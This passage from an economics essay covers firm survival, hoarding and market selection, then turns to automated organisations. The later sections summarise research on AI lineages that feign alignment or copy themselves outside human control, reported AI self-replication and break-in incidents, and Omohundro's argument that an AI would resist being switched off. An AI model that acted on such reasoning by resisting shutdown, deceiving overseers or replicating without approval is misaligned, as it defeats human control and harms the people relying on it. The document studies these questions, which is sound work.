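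The census takes place every five years, so it misses a factory that opens in 1978 and closes in 1981. A factory closure also doesn't always mean that the firm failed, since a healthy company may close one site and expand another.

### Whether better firms grow

Market selection can also work without closures, if firms that earn more grow faster. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, looked for this pattern in large samples of Italian and French industrial firms.

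Bottazzi and colleagues tested two ways efficiency might help a firm grow. An efficient firm might win customers directly, perhaps by charging less, or it might earn more on each sale and use the money to expand, which matters most if outside finance is hard to get. They found that efficient firms do earn more, and continue to do so, but that productivity and profitability are at most weakly connected with growth, and in some cases may not be connected at all. The pattern holds across industries and in both countries, and they conclude that selection is much weaker than economists usually assume.

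Lax or unambitious managers could explain why successful firms fail to expand, but so could profit maximisation. A firm at its payout barrier pays out any further earnings, so it stops growing however much it earns. A high-earning bakery that stays the same size for 20 years may have a lazy owner or one who withdraws the amount that maximises profit. A researcher would need to know what happened to the money to tell the two apart.

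Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, extended the comparison to manufacturing in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. They divided each industry's productivity growth into the part due to firms improving and the part due to better firms gaining market share.

Suppose a town's workers are split equally between a bakery that makes 10 loaves an hour per worker and one that makes 8. The average is 9. It rises to 9.2 if the better bakery's share of the workers grows to 60 per cent. It also rises to 9.2 if neither bakery gains workers but both learn to make an extra 0.2 loaves an hour per worker. The Price equation splits a change in the average into selection, which here is the shift of workers, and transmission, which here is the learning.

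In all four countries, learning within firms contributed more than selection between them. Dosi and colleagues also found that a firm's recent improvement predicts its growth better than its lead over competitors does. A firm that is far ahead but not improving does not reliably gain market share, although Friedman's argument requires that it does.

These results cover only firms that survived to be measured. A bakery that closes during the year has no growth rate for that year, so comparing growth rates leaves out selection through closure. Competition may also cause some of the learning. For the American car dealers that became better run under competition without closing, the improvement would count entirely as learning, even though their rivals prompted it.

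### How long companies last

Young firms are more likely to fail than old ones. In *The Growth and Failure of U.S. Manufacturing Plants*, Dunne, Roberts and Samuelson (1989) followed more than 200,000 factories that opened between 1967 and 1977 and found that older and larger factories failed less often.

Some firms probably become safer as they get older, because they build up reserves and regular customers or because stable routines make them reliable. But the failure rate can fall with age even if no firm becomes safer. Suppose half of all new bakeries have a 20 per cent chance of closing each year, the other half have a 5 per cent chance, and these chances never change. In the first year, 12.5 per cent close. After ten years most of the fragile ones have gone, and the yearly closure rate among the survivors is about 7 per cent. A researcher who has only ages and closing dates cannot tell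 whether individual bakeries became safer or the fragile ones closed first.

The effect of size is just as hard to interpret, because a large reserve protects a firm, but a firm also has to survive for some time before it can become large.

Among large listed companies, by contrast, the chance of disappearing in a given year was about the same at any age. This finding comes from *The Mortality of Companies* (Daepp, Hamilton, West and Bettencourt, 2015), which covers more than 25,000 companies whose shares traded in North America at some point between 1950 and 2009. In every sector, half the companies disappeared within about a decade of listing, which implies a risk of about 7 per cent a year. At that rate, about one in a thousand would last a century.

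A payout barrier produces roughly this kind of risk, but a firm that pays out less than it earns tends to become safer with age. If a large minority of listed companies did this and nothing else threatened them, the overall risk should fall with age as the other companies disappeared.

However, most of the companies that vanished had not failed. Geoffrey West, one of the four researchers, reports in his book *Scale* (2017) that about 45 per cent had merged or been bought, and only about 9 per cent had gone bankrupt or been liquidated. If those proportions apply at every age, the risk of bankruptcy or liquidation is about 0.6 per cent a year.

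Some mergers rescue a company that would otherwise have failed, so 0.6 per cent may be too low. Other mergers happen because a company is doing well or has saved enough cash to attract buyers. These are not failures in Dutta and Radner's terms, and counting every company that disappears as a failure makes successful companies look fragile. Sixty years is also too short to show much about firms that might last forever.

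### Staying open on poor returns

An owner can also close a firm that is making money, or keep one open that makes very little. Gimeno, Folta, Cooper and Woo argue in *Survival of the Fittest?* (1997) that each owner closes the business when its performance falls below a personal threshold. That threshold depends on what else the owner could do for a living, how much the owner enjoys running the business, and how hard it would be to change occupation.

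Suppose two bakers each make $45,000 a year from their shops. One could earn $70,000 running a hotel kitchen, and the other could earn $30,000 as a shop assistant. The first may well close their shop and the second will probably keep theirs open, although the two shops perform equally well.

Gimeno and colleagues studied 1,547 people who had started businesses in the United States and found strong support for the idea that owners keep a firm going as long as its results stay above a personal threshold, which depends partly on their alternatives. Firms whose owners had low thresholds often continued despite comparatively weak results. An old firm may therefore have lasted because its owner had no better option.

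The second baker keeps a poor business going year after year, as a survival-maximiser would, but a profit-maximiser would also stay open because $45,000 is the most this baker can earn anywhere. An owner who accepts less money because the work is enjoyable is a harder case. The choice may be sensible, but it does not maximise profit as Dutta and Radner define it, since enjoyment is not money withdrawn from the business that investors can share.

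Lenders can keep firms going too. Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008), in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, describe how large Japanese banks kept lending to "zombies", companies that could not otherwise have paid their debts. They counted a company as a zombie if its interest payments were so low that its bank must have been subsidising it. After the mid-1990s, more than a quarter of the listed companies they studied met this test.

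The banks also had to consider their own survival. If a bank admitted that a borrower could not repay, it had to write off the loan, which would reduce its capital, possibly below the regulator's minimum. Lending the borrower more money postponed the problem for both the bank and the borrower.

Zombie companies also held on to workers and customers, which reduced the earnings of healthy firms and discouraged new ones from opening. Caballero and colleagues found that healthy companies invested less and hired fewer people in industries with many zombies. The effect resembles that of spite, since weak firms survived while stronger ones suffered, but the banks bore much of the cost.

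Dutta and Radner expected investors to tire of repeated rescues as the cost rose. In Japan, the lenders' own difficulties made them willing to keep rescuing firms for years after an outside investor would have refused.

### What a large cash reserve reveals

Companies' cash holdings might reveal their owners' aims, even if the owners rarely state them, because a company that maximises its chance of survival hoards cash. Boileau and Moyen (2010), in *Corporate Cash Savings*, report that cash roughly doubled as a share of North American companies' assets between 1971 and 2006. Earlier research had linked the increase to less predictable cash flows, and Boileau and Moyen asked why unpredictability would make companies hold more cash.

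A company may save cash as a precaution because it worries about the future, as when a bakery saves in case a supermarket opens next year. It may also need liquidity, meaning enough cash to cover its bills as they fall due. For example, a bakery might keep $20,000 in the bank because customers pay late and wages are due on Friday. Boileau and Moyen find that liquidity best explains how the change in cash flows led companies to nearly double their cash holdings.

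This makes the rise in cash weaker evidence that companies had begun to care more about survival. Even if they had held the extra cash as a precaution, that would not have been good evidence, because a profit-maximiser's best payout barrier also rises when earnings become less predictable.

Berkshire Hathaway, the American conglomerate that Warren Buffett ran for six decades, held more than $300 billion in cash and Treasury bills at the end of 2024. In a February 2025 letter to shareholders, Buffett noted that the company had paid only one cash dividend under his management, in 1967, though it has also returned money by buying back shares. He also wrote that Berkshire would never prefer holding cash to owning good businesses. A large reserve may be protection against ruin or money waiting to be invested, and is often both, so Berkshire's cash balance and dividend record might make it look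 like a survival-maximiser even if it isn't one.

### A laboratory test of what people aim at

In a laboratory, a researcher can set the odds, calculate the best policy and see whether people follow it. Ryan Oprea did this in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, which turns Dutta and Radner's model of a single firm into a computer game.

Each player starts a round with 40 points of cash. Five times a second, the balance rises or falls by a fixed amount, and a rise is slightly more likely. Before the round starts, the player sets a barrier, and the computer withdraws any cash above it. If the balance reaches zero, the account is bankrupt and stays there until the round ends.

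The round also has a small, constant chance of ending at each step, and any cash still in the account is then lost. This chance takes the place of interest by making a point withdrawn later worth less than one withdrawn now.

The instructions (Oprea 2014, *Supplement to "Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment"*) tell players several times that only withdrawals count. Players earned 5 cents for each point they withdrew in a round beyond the first 30, and they kept this money even if they went bankrupt. The game paid nothing for surviving.

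In the main experiment, each person played 40 rounds under one of two sets of odds. The best barrier was about 7 points in both, so to make the most money a player should have taken out 33 points at once and left the rest. A player who did this would usually still be solvent at the end of the round under one set of odds, but only 15 per cent of the time under the other.

Players soon moved towards the best barrier when profit and survival went together, but kept setting it too high when the two conflicted. They gave up money, apparently to avoid bankruptcy, even though bankruptcy cost them nothing beyond what the best policy already allowed for.

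### Why fear of risk does not explain it

Oprea points out that the risk of bankruptcy and the risk to a player's earnings mostly move in opposite directions here. A dislike of risk therefore does not easily explain why players keep a reserve, even though a reserve feels safe. Players can lose the cash in the account through a run of bad luck or when the round ends, but they keep whatever they have withdrawn. Someone who could not bear any uncertainty about earnings would set the barrier at zero, take all 40 points immediately and go bankrupt on purpose.

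Oprea calculated the best barrier for people with different attitudes to risk. When survival and profit conflict, someone almost indifferent to risk should choose 7 points, someone moderately averse to it 4, and someone extremely averse 0. Risk aversion therefore lowers the best barrier, but the players set theirs above it. The median player could have earned more on average, with less uncertainty, by moving to the best barrier.

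Caution also doesn't explain how the players' barriers differed between the two sets of odds. In Oprea's calculation, a moderately cautious player should set a lower barrier when survival is unlikely (4 points) than when it is likely (7 points), but the players set a higher one when survival was unlikely.

A very high barrier makes earnings less variable because the player withdraws hardly anything. Oprea replies that a low barrier makes them just as steady but reduces expected earnings much less. Under the odds that favour survival, barriers of 8 and 40 carry similar risk, but a player can expect to earn twice as much with 8.

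Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, does not fit well either, because bankrupt players keep everything they have already withdrawn. They do lose the chance to withdraw more, and Oprea accepts that if people count this as a loss, the wish to survive might be related to loss aversion.

### More feedback, more accounts and other players

The players may have needed more practice. In one variation, 23 people at the University of California, Santa Cruz, set a single barrier for four separate accounts, so they saw four results in every round. Another 11 played with one account under the same odds. The best barrier was 10.84, which gave an account a 33 per cent chance of surviving. With four accounts, the chance that at least one would survive was 80 per cent, so Oprea expected bankruptcy to matter less to players.

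It seems to have made little difference. After the early rounds the barriers stopped falling, and in the last tenth of the 50 rounds the median was 23 with four accounts and 24.5 with one, more than twice the best level. Oprea found no statistically significant difference between the groups, although with so few people the test could easily have missed a small one. (Oprea dropped a second group of 11 from the comparison because one of them had announced a strategy to the whole room. Including them would not have changed the conclusion.)

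Under the rules of the game, raising the barrier from 10.84 to 24.5 increases an account's chance of surviving from 33 per cent to about 77 per cent and reduces average withdrawals from about 42 points to about 35. By hoarding, the players were giving up roughly a sixth of their withdrawals to more than double their chance of survival.

In an earlier version of the experiment, 130 people played 60 rounds each and could pause at any time to move the barrier. Oprea varied the best barrier separately from the chance of surviving at it:

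| Best barrier | Chance of surviving at the best barrier | What players did |
|---|---|---|
| 10.84 | 88% | Settled near the best barrier |
| 22.01 | 88% | Settled near the best barrier |
| 10.84 | 33% | Stayed far above it |
| 22.10 | 34% | Stayed far above it |

When survival was likely, players adjusted well to whether the best barrier was 11 or 22. When survival was unlikely, they chose similar barriers in both cases, as if they had stopped considering profit. They could find a good barrier in a game this difficult, so confusion about the rules does not fully explain the hoarding.

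Most players also used the right kind of policy. In a typical round, 84 per cent of them made only one large withdrawal, and after that took out only any excess above the barrier. When players moved the barrier during a round, they lowered it 70 per cent of the time. Some may have lowered it as their balance shrank because they wrongly thought the round was more likely to end the longer it lasted, although others may have been learning.

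In this version, bankrupt players had nothing to do until the next round, so they may have hoarded to avoid boredom. Oprea designed the main experiment to rule this out. Players set the barrier once and then only watched, whether or not they went bankrupt, and they still hoarded.

Two other variations resembled a market more closely. In one, players could see the barriers and results of two other players, so they could copy whoever had withdrawn the most. In the other, instead of managing an account, players chose between two firms that used earlier participants' barriers, and earned whatever their chosen firm paid out. *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* reports that none of the changes to the feedback, the odds or the framing eliminated the bias.

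The bias affects the argument about finance if people keep it when they invest in someone else's firm. In Dutta and Radner's model, an owner can hoard only with slack, and investors who themselves prefer a firm that lasts would give the owner more freedom to do so. But professional investors with large sums at stake may behave differently from people playing for 5 cents a point.

### Wanting to survive or expecting it to pay

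Oprea attributes the hoarding to a widespread bias towards survival. Going bankrupt affected how players changed their barrier for the next round, even after allowing for how much they had withdrawn. Someone interested only in money would have no reason to react to bankruptcy itself.

But the players may not have wanted survival for its own sake. People who stay in business usually earn more than people who don't, and the players may have applied this rule of thumb to a game where it fails. Oprea leans towards this explanation, describing hoarders as mistakenly associating earnings with survival. The two explanations lead to the same barrier in the laboratory, but not necessarily outside it. An owner who hoards by mistake might stop on an accountant's advice, while one who wants the firm to last would keep hoarding.

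Dutta and Radner's result about slack requires some owners to put survival ahead of profit when they can afford to, and either kind of owner meets that requirement. The experiment is the best evidence that such people are common. It does not show that a market would favour them, because hoarders and profit-maximisers never competed with each other and every bankrupt player started the next round with 40 points.

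The players also could not have made an account last forever, even if the rounds had never ended. They could choose only a fixed barrier, and an account with a capped balance is certain to fail eventually. Under the odds in the four-account version, an account would last an average of about 18 seconds with the best barrier and about 100 seconds with a barrier of 24.5.

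## What the models predict for automated organisations

No automated organisation has a record long enough to compare with these models, and Dutta and Radner did not have AI in mind. But their equations contain nothing specific to people, so one can change a single condition to match an automated organisation and work out the consequences. The predictions below about owners, copying and shared models are inferred this way, not observed. The examples use the same bakery chain as before, which earns an average of $1 million a year with a standard deviation of $2 million.

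### With nobody to pay

Suppose AI systems run the chain and nobody owns it. It still has to pay for flour, electricity and computing, but nobody withdraws money. If the chain starts with $5.74 million, it therefore has a 94 per cent chance of never failing, whatever its AI managers are trying to achieve.

The chain pays out as little as a survival-maximiser would, but it might choose a different line of business. A survival-maximiser would switch from running shops to supplying hospitals, which would raise the chance of survival to 99.7 per cent. Managers with another aim might keep the shops or try something riskier.

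The managers might also want to spend the money. If the founder had told them to give bread to the poor, every free loaf would reduce the reserve just as a withdrawal does. Giving away $500,000 worth of bread a year would cut the chance of never failing to 76 per cent. Managers who wanted to maximise the present value of their gifts would face the same problem as a profit-maximiser. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, they would give away everything above $5.74 million, and the chain would last 27.5 years on average. At 1 per cent, they would hold $15.2 million, and the chain would last about 4,000 years on average. Having no owner is therefore only one possible reason for an organisation to keep the money it needs to last.

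An ownerless chain also needs start-up money. Investors would get nothing from the chain, so the money has to come from a gift or from another ownerless organisation. If donors founded one such chain a year while investors founded a hundred profit-maximising ones, the ownerless chains would become the majority only after about 2,900 years.

Copying could make this much faster. Suppose an ownerless chain splits in two whenever its reserve doubles, and each copy finds equally good customers. The same equations then give a doubling in the number of chains about every five years on average, and the descendants of a single chain could outnumber the profit-maximisers in roughly 60 years. But the speed comes from reinvesting in copies, which organisations with owners can also do, and if good customers were that easy to find, investors would fund more chains too.

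### Whether the law allows it

Some organisations can legally exist without owners. Charitable foundations have none, although people still govern them. In Denmark, foundations control several large companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk.

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the American law professor Shawn Bayern described a way to run a company without people. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a flexible type of American company whose owners are called members. Under Bayern's method, a founder sets up an LLC, signs an agreement that commits it to do whatever a program decides, and then resigns as its only member. Other lawyers dispute Bayern's reading of the statutes. Lynn LoPucki accepted that reading in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and argued that governments could not effectively ban such companies,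 because a company can easily move to a more permissive jurisdiction and officials often don't know who controls it. LoPucki expected these companies to prosper first in crime.

Current rules in major jurisdictions make it harder to run a company without owners or human directors. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be human, and an LLC there dissolves if it loses its last member and nobody replaces them. A British company needs at least one human director. None of these rules requires a human to make the decisions. In *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of automated firms, most countries still require human directors, but those directors increasingly leave much or all of their work to AI. Only a few companies have no human control even in theory. The scenario is not a forecast, but the loophole it describes already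 exists. A company could also have an owner on paper who never withdraws anything, and in Dutta and Radner's model it would behave as if it had no owner.

### With near-instant copying

Copying also gives investors more power. They can insist on profit in Dutta and Radner's exceptional case, where copying is instant and unlimited. Automated firms of the kind Patel describes would come close to this case if their owners let others copy them. An investor could choose an AI manager's payout barrier and replace any manager that held money back.

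Cheap copying would also make each firm less worth protecting, because it would cost less to replace. With sunk costs of $2 million, the best reserve for investors is $2.8 million, and the chain has a 20 per cent chance of failing before it pays anything out. If software cut the sunk costs to $200,000, the best reserve would fall to about $870,000, and the chance of failing before the first payment would rise to 63 per cent. Investors would still be better off, because each dollar would return about $2.79 on average instead of $1.40.

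Automated firms with demanding investors should therefore be short-lived, and those without owners should last longer. Investors have no power over an ownerless chain that can cover its costs from its own earnings, though they can fund its competitors. If competition halved the chain's average earnings, its chance of never failing would fall from 94 to 76 per cent. A chain that paid its owners half a million dollars a year would be certain to fail in the same market unless it cut those payments.

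### With shared models

Suppose a hundred chains each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year. If they fail for unrelated reasons, at least one will almost certainly still be open after a century. If they all run on the same AI model and fail only when it does, the chance that any will still be open is 37 per cent. A faulty update or a successful cyberattack could close all of them on the same day.

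The Brennan-Lo rule favours lineages that spread such risks, even if some members grow more slowly as a result. If investors each pick whichever model has the best results, they concentrate the risks instead. In *Looking back from 2041*, some governments worry about this and support a variety of management software, while elsewhere nearly every firm ends up with the same kind.

### When people choose which systems to restart

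Lo and Zhao extend the Brennan-Lo model to lineages of AI instances to ask when natural selection would favour AI that benefits people. They start from the idea that, after a shared failure, people may decide which AI systems to restart and may prefer those that have been useful to them. Each instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard model. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year.

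In each cycle, an instance either uses all its resources to produce more instances or gives up a fraction $c$ of those resources to provide a service to people, such as maintaining infrastructure. Lo and Zhao call the first choice self-directed and the second aligned. All instances in a lineage inherit the same probability $f$ of choosing service. In a large lineage, $f$ is also the share of instances that serve people.

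In an ordinary cycle, a self-directed instance leaves $m$ successors and an aligned one leaves $m(1-c)$. With probability $p$, a failure hits the whole lineage instead. Each instance then leaves $h_A$ successors through the lineage's own capacity to restore itself, plus $h_H$ more if people restore it. People restore an aligned instance with probability $a$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-a$, so $a$ measures how accurately they direct their help. The lineage's long-run growth rate is

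$$p\ln\left[(1-a)h_H + h_A + f(2a-1)h_H\right] + (1-p)\ln\left[m(1-fc)\right].$$

Serving people makes the first term larger and the second smaller. It works like insurance, with a small cost in every ordinary cycle and a benefit after a failure. Selection favours the share with the highest growth rate, which is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\frac{1-a}{2a-1} - (1-p)\frac{h_A/h_H}{2a-1},$$

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is greater than one. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second allows for the self-directed instances that people restore by mistake, and the third for what the lineage can restore by itself.

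The benefit to people does not appear in the formula. If a service makes people richer and they then support every lineage equally, a lineage that provides no service gains just as much without paying the cost. Selection favours service only if people single out those who provided it, and only if their accuracy exceeds

$$\frac{(1-p)c(1+h_A/h_H)+p}{(1-p)c+2p}.$$

The lineage must also depend on people enough. Selection favours no service at all unless

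$$\frac{h_A}{h_H} < \frac{(2a-1)p}{(1-p)c} - (1-a).$$

Lo and Zhao illustrate these limits with a 2 per cent chance of failure in each cycle and a service that takes 10 per cent of an instance's resources. The table uses the same figures.

| How accurately people direct their help | The lineage's own restoration, compared with people's | Share of instances that serve people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 20% |
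| 95% | None | 14.6% |
| 95% | 5% as much | 9.1% |
| 95% | 13.4% as much or more | None |
| 85.5% or less | None | None |

Only a fifth of the instances serve people, even with perfect accuracy and complete dependence on them, because failures are too rare to justify more insurance.

### When favoured alignment is too little

A lineage can do best with a share of aligned instances that is too small for people to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, each aligned instance raises human population growth and each self-directed one lowers it, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If $\beta_+$ is the benefit of aligned activity, $\beta_-$ the harm of self-directed activity, $\gamma$ human population growth without AI, and $\Lambda$ the upper limit on AI's influence, people need an aligned share of at least

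$$\frac{\beta_- - \gamma/\Lambda}{\beta_+ + \beta_-}.$$

If AI's influence has no limit, $\gamma/\Lambda$ is zero.

The result also requires AI to be able to outgrow people without their help. With $M$ AI cycles in each human generation, the growth condition is

$$M\left[p\ln h_A + (1-p)\ln m\right] > \gamma.$$

In the third row of the table, selection favours an aligned share of 9.1 per cent. If each self-directed instance leaves 1.5 successors in an ordinary cycle, each instance that people restore adds one successor, and a human generation spans 50 cycles, then the left side of the growth condition is about 17. This is far above any plausible rate of human population growth.

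If self-directed activity does half as much harm as aligned activity does good, and AI's influence has no limit, people need a third of AI instances to serve them. In the model only 9.1 per cent do, and the human population eventually falls to zero. For humans and AI to coexist, aligned activity would have to do about ten times as much good as self-directed activity does harm.

If AI lineages cannot restore themselves at all, the growth condition fails, because without people they lose the help they need after each failure. When people become scarce, failures shrink the AI population, which reduces the harm it does and allows the human population to recover. But with the figures above, the growth condition holds if a lineage can restore even about one instance in 400 million by itself, because a long run of ordinary cycles makes up for even a catastrophic loss.

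Rewards in ordinary times have a much larger effect than rescue after a failure. Suppose people also give extra resources to the instances they favour, with the same 95 per cent accuracy. If the reward is worth at least 11 per cent of what an instance would normally produce, an instance gains at least as much from service as it gives up in every cycle, and selection favours full alignment.

### How the incentive wears away

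A lineage might invest in its own backups instead of serving people. In the example, service uses a tenth of an instance's resources and adds an average of 0.9 successors after a failure, which is equivalent to nine successors per unit of resources. If backups add more than nine per unit, selection favours only backups and the favoured aligned share drops to zero.

Growth can have the same effect. If people have a fixed total capacity to restore instances, each instance gets less help on average as the number of instances grows, while its own backups work as well as before. Starting from the third row of the table, selection stops favouring any service once the AI population has grown to 2.7 times its original size, which takes three ordinary cycles. The makeup of the population would take longer to change.

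People may also stop choosing carefully. Checking which systems have been useful takes effort, and everyone benefits from the result, including those who didn't check. If people who check get no extra benefit, selection among people favours those who leave the checking to others.

These results assume that the instances in a lineage act independently, so that some serve people while others do not. An automated company whose copies all follow the same instruction would not hedge in this way. Lo and Zhao find that selection then favours either full alignment or no alignment. With the table's figures and 95 per cent accuracy, it favours no alignment, even if the lineage has no backups.

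People could also impose penalties instead of relying on rewards. Lo and Zhao consider a case in which people misjudge one instance in ten and reduce the number of successors left by any instance they judge to be self-directed. Service again uses 10 per cent of an instance's resources, pretending to serve uses 15 per cent, and copying itself outside human control uses 20 per cent. They find that genuine service wins only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Below that range, instances that ignore people do better. Above it, honest instances lose so much when people misjudge them that pretence does better. If people later stop controlling AI and help every instance equally, selection starts to undo what the penalties achieved. If service uses 5 per cent of resources and a human generation lasts 50 cycles, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 8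 per cent of its previous value in one generation.

Nobody has good estimates of these quantities. Lo and Zhao drew values at random from wide ranges. When they assumed no rewards in ordinary times and no self-restoration, the favoured share was enough for people in 2.4 per cent of draws. With a 20 per cent reward, it was enough in 36.4 per cent. They stress that these percentages are not probabilities of what will happen.

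An organisation can use saved cash to restore itself after a failure. An ownerless chain that never pays out its profits builds up this cash, so it has less to gain from people's goodwill. Hoarding makes the chain likely to last, but by Lo and Zhao's reasoning it would also weaken selection for serving people.

### Whether competition breeds selfish AI

Lo and Zhao assume that AI lineages compete to multiply. Other researchers disagree about whether people will lose control of that competition and, if they do, what it will favour.

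Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks calls an AI system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. Hendrycks expects AI to meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Even a model trained from scratch resembles its predecessors if its developers reuse data and methods from them.

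Hendrycks imagines one company that forbids its AI agents to break the law and another that tells them only not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they will sometimes earn more, and other companies will adopt the same rule. As competition pushes companies to let agents make more decisions, people check the agents less. But the extra options are an advantage only if nobody else reacts. Suppliers might refuse to deal with an agent that cheats, and an agent that misjudges the risk of getting caught will cost its company money.

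Boudry and Friederich deny that meeting Lewontin's conditions is enough to make AI selfish. In a summary of their paper, they point out that the conditions require some individuals to reproduce more than others, for whatever reason. Nobody chooses which animals breed in nature, but a farmer does and may choose the most docile. Boudry and Friederich think AI development is more like farming, because developers, customers and regulators all favour obedient and helpful systems. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI could be a grave danger if it went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

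Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. But they are much less confident that breeding would keep AI under control. Boudry quotes their main objection in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Breeding usually makes animals no harder to control, they argue, but AI developers select for cognitive capacity, which could close the cognitive gap that makes control possible. Müller and his co-authors add that many different people copy and modify AI. An online platform may prefer an agent that holds users' attention, while criminals may prefer one that is good at attacking computers.

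Boudry, a philosopher, replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Many farmers and dog owners shaped crops and dogs without a central plan, and their different tastes led to many breeds instead of one. He argues that if criminals breed a dangerous AI system, the harm comes from what they wanted. Boudry also notes that programmers have selected chess programs for strength for decades without making them any harder to control.

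The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code. Müller and colleagues think it comes closer to an ecosystem. Boudry answers that human researchers still choose the tests that determine which agents have successors.

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic faults. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which AI systems broke into computers to do so. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but think the abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Because the damage could be irreversible, they want regulation before anyone is certain of the danger. They also want centralised, complete human control over AI reproduction,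 according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders judged animals by their appearance and behaviour for thousands of years, and that excessive caution also has drawbacks. Boudry also argues that a moth's disguise counts as deception because it helps the moth's genes spread, while a chatbot's false statement does nothing to produce more copies of the chatbot. That may be true if the developer corrects every lie it finds, but it is less convincing if a lie wins customers and the developer then runs more copies.

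Boudry and Friederich reject Hendrycks's premise that competition between companies is enough like natural selection to favour selfishness. Boudry also rejects the premise of Müller and colleagues that cleverer systems will be harder to control. Müller and colleagues, for their part, reject the premise that people who control reproduction can control what they breed. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) list Ramsey and Tao (2026), Hendrycks, and Müller's group among those who warn that AI may begin to evolve in uncontrolled ways.

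Breeders can also get traits they did not intend. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, charging agents for the length of their output also made their answers less accurate. Control can also fail seriously without evolution in the wild. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had been domesticated in Boudry's sense. The incident supports Müller and colleagues' doubts about control, but it isn't evidence that selection had made AI selfish.

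An ownerless organisation that paid for its own computing and made its own copies would not fit neatly into either the breeder or the ecosystem category. Nobody would decide when it reproduced, but customers could still refuse to buy from it. Customers would be reasonable breeders if they could tell good service from bad, but poor ones if most of the harm fell on other people. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction until it has measurable thresholds. For organisations, one might measure how much of their computing they pay for themselves and whether anyone has to approve a copy.

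### Having a reason to persist

AI systems might also try to preserve themselves even if they were never selected for it. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running and acquire resources, because it can't pursue the goal otherwise. A system told only to deliver bread would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off before the bread arrived.

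This claim, often called instrumental convergence, does not depend on competition, copying or generations. It could be true of the first capable system anyone builds, but only if that system plans ahead and has a goal it could not achieve if it were shut down. Selection for persistence needs a population whose members differ, but no member has to plan or want anything. Hendrycks uses both ideas. Boudry accepts that selection can produce selfish creatures but finds instrumental convergence weak and speculative.

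Suppose a founder tells one AI-run bakery chain to feed a town for ten years and then close, and another to feed it indefinitely. By Omohundro's argument, the first chain has reason to protect itself only for those ten years. Selection leaves only the second chain operating after the tenth year, even if neither did anything to protect itself.

A reason to persist also need not outweigh everything else. Dutta and Radner's profit-maximising firm has a reason to survive, but it stops adding to its reserve at the payout barrier, even though this means it will eventually fail. An AI system could similarly value its survival as a means to its goals and still accept shutdown if resisting would set those goals back too much. Omohundro's argument is more worrying for goals that never end and lose little value with delay, because the best reserve grows as the discount rate falls.

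### When organisations no longer need workers

People could also lose influence over organisations even if no AI system tried to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, buy things, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over more of these roles, that dependence weakens. A government that collects most of its taxes from automated companies, for example, has less need to keep its citizens healthy and educated.

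Ownership would then matter more, as the bakery chain's accounts show. Suppose the chain takes in $10 million a year and spends $6 million on wages and $3 million on everything else, leaving earnings of $1 million. If the owners withdraw all of that, workers and owners together receive $7 million. Now suppose AI does all the work for $2 million. Wages fall to zero and earnings rise to $5 million. If the owners withdraw all of it, they receive $5 million, though there may be few of them. If the chain has no owners, people receive money from it only through taxes and its suppliers. Owners' withdrawals, which make a profit-maximising firm certain to fail, would therefore also be one of the main ways people received income in an automated economy.

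Lo and Zhao describe a related way for people to lose control. In their model, people who remain able to manage without AI have fewer children in normal times but are protected when AI fails. The share of people who stay independent tends towards the chance of such a failure in a human generation divided by the proportion by which independence reduces the number of children. If that reduction is 30 per cent and the chance of failure is 12 per cent, 40 per cent of people stay independent. If AI becomes more reliable and the chance falls to 3 per cent, only 10 per cent stay independent, and the penalties that people can impose on AI fall to a quarter of what they were.

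## Experiments with AI agents that can go bankrupt

Lo and Zhao had to assume how fast their lineages would multiply and fail. In an experiment, researchers can set those conditions. Pilgrim and colleagues created small populations of AI agents that had to earn money, removed those that ran out, and replaced them with altered copies of the top earners.

Each population had 20 agents, all running on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompts, or standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

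In one market, a wrong answer cost the agent 500 units. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the population. To replace it, a program picked one of the five survivors with the highest earnings per round and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt. The new agent started with the rewritten prompt and another 1,000 units.

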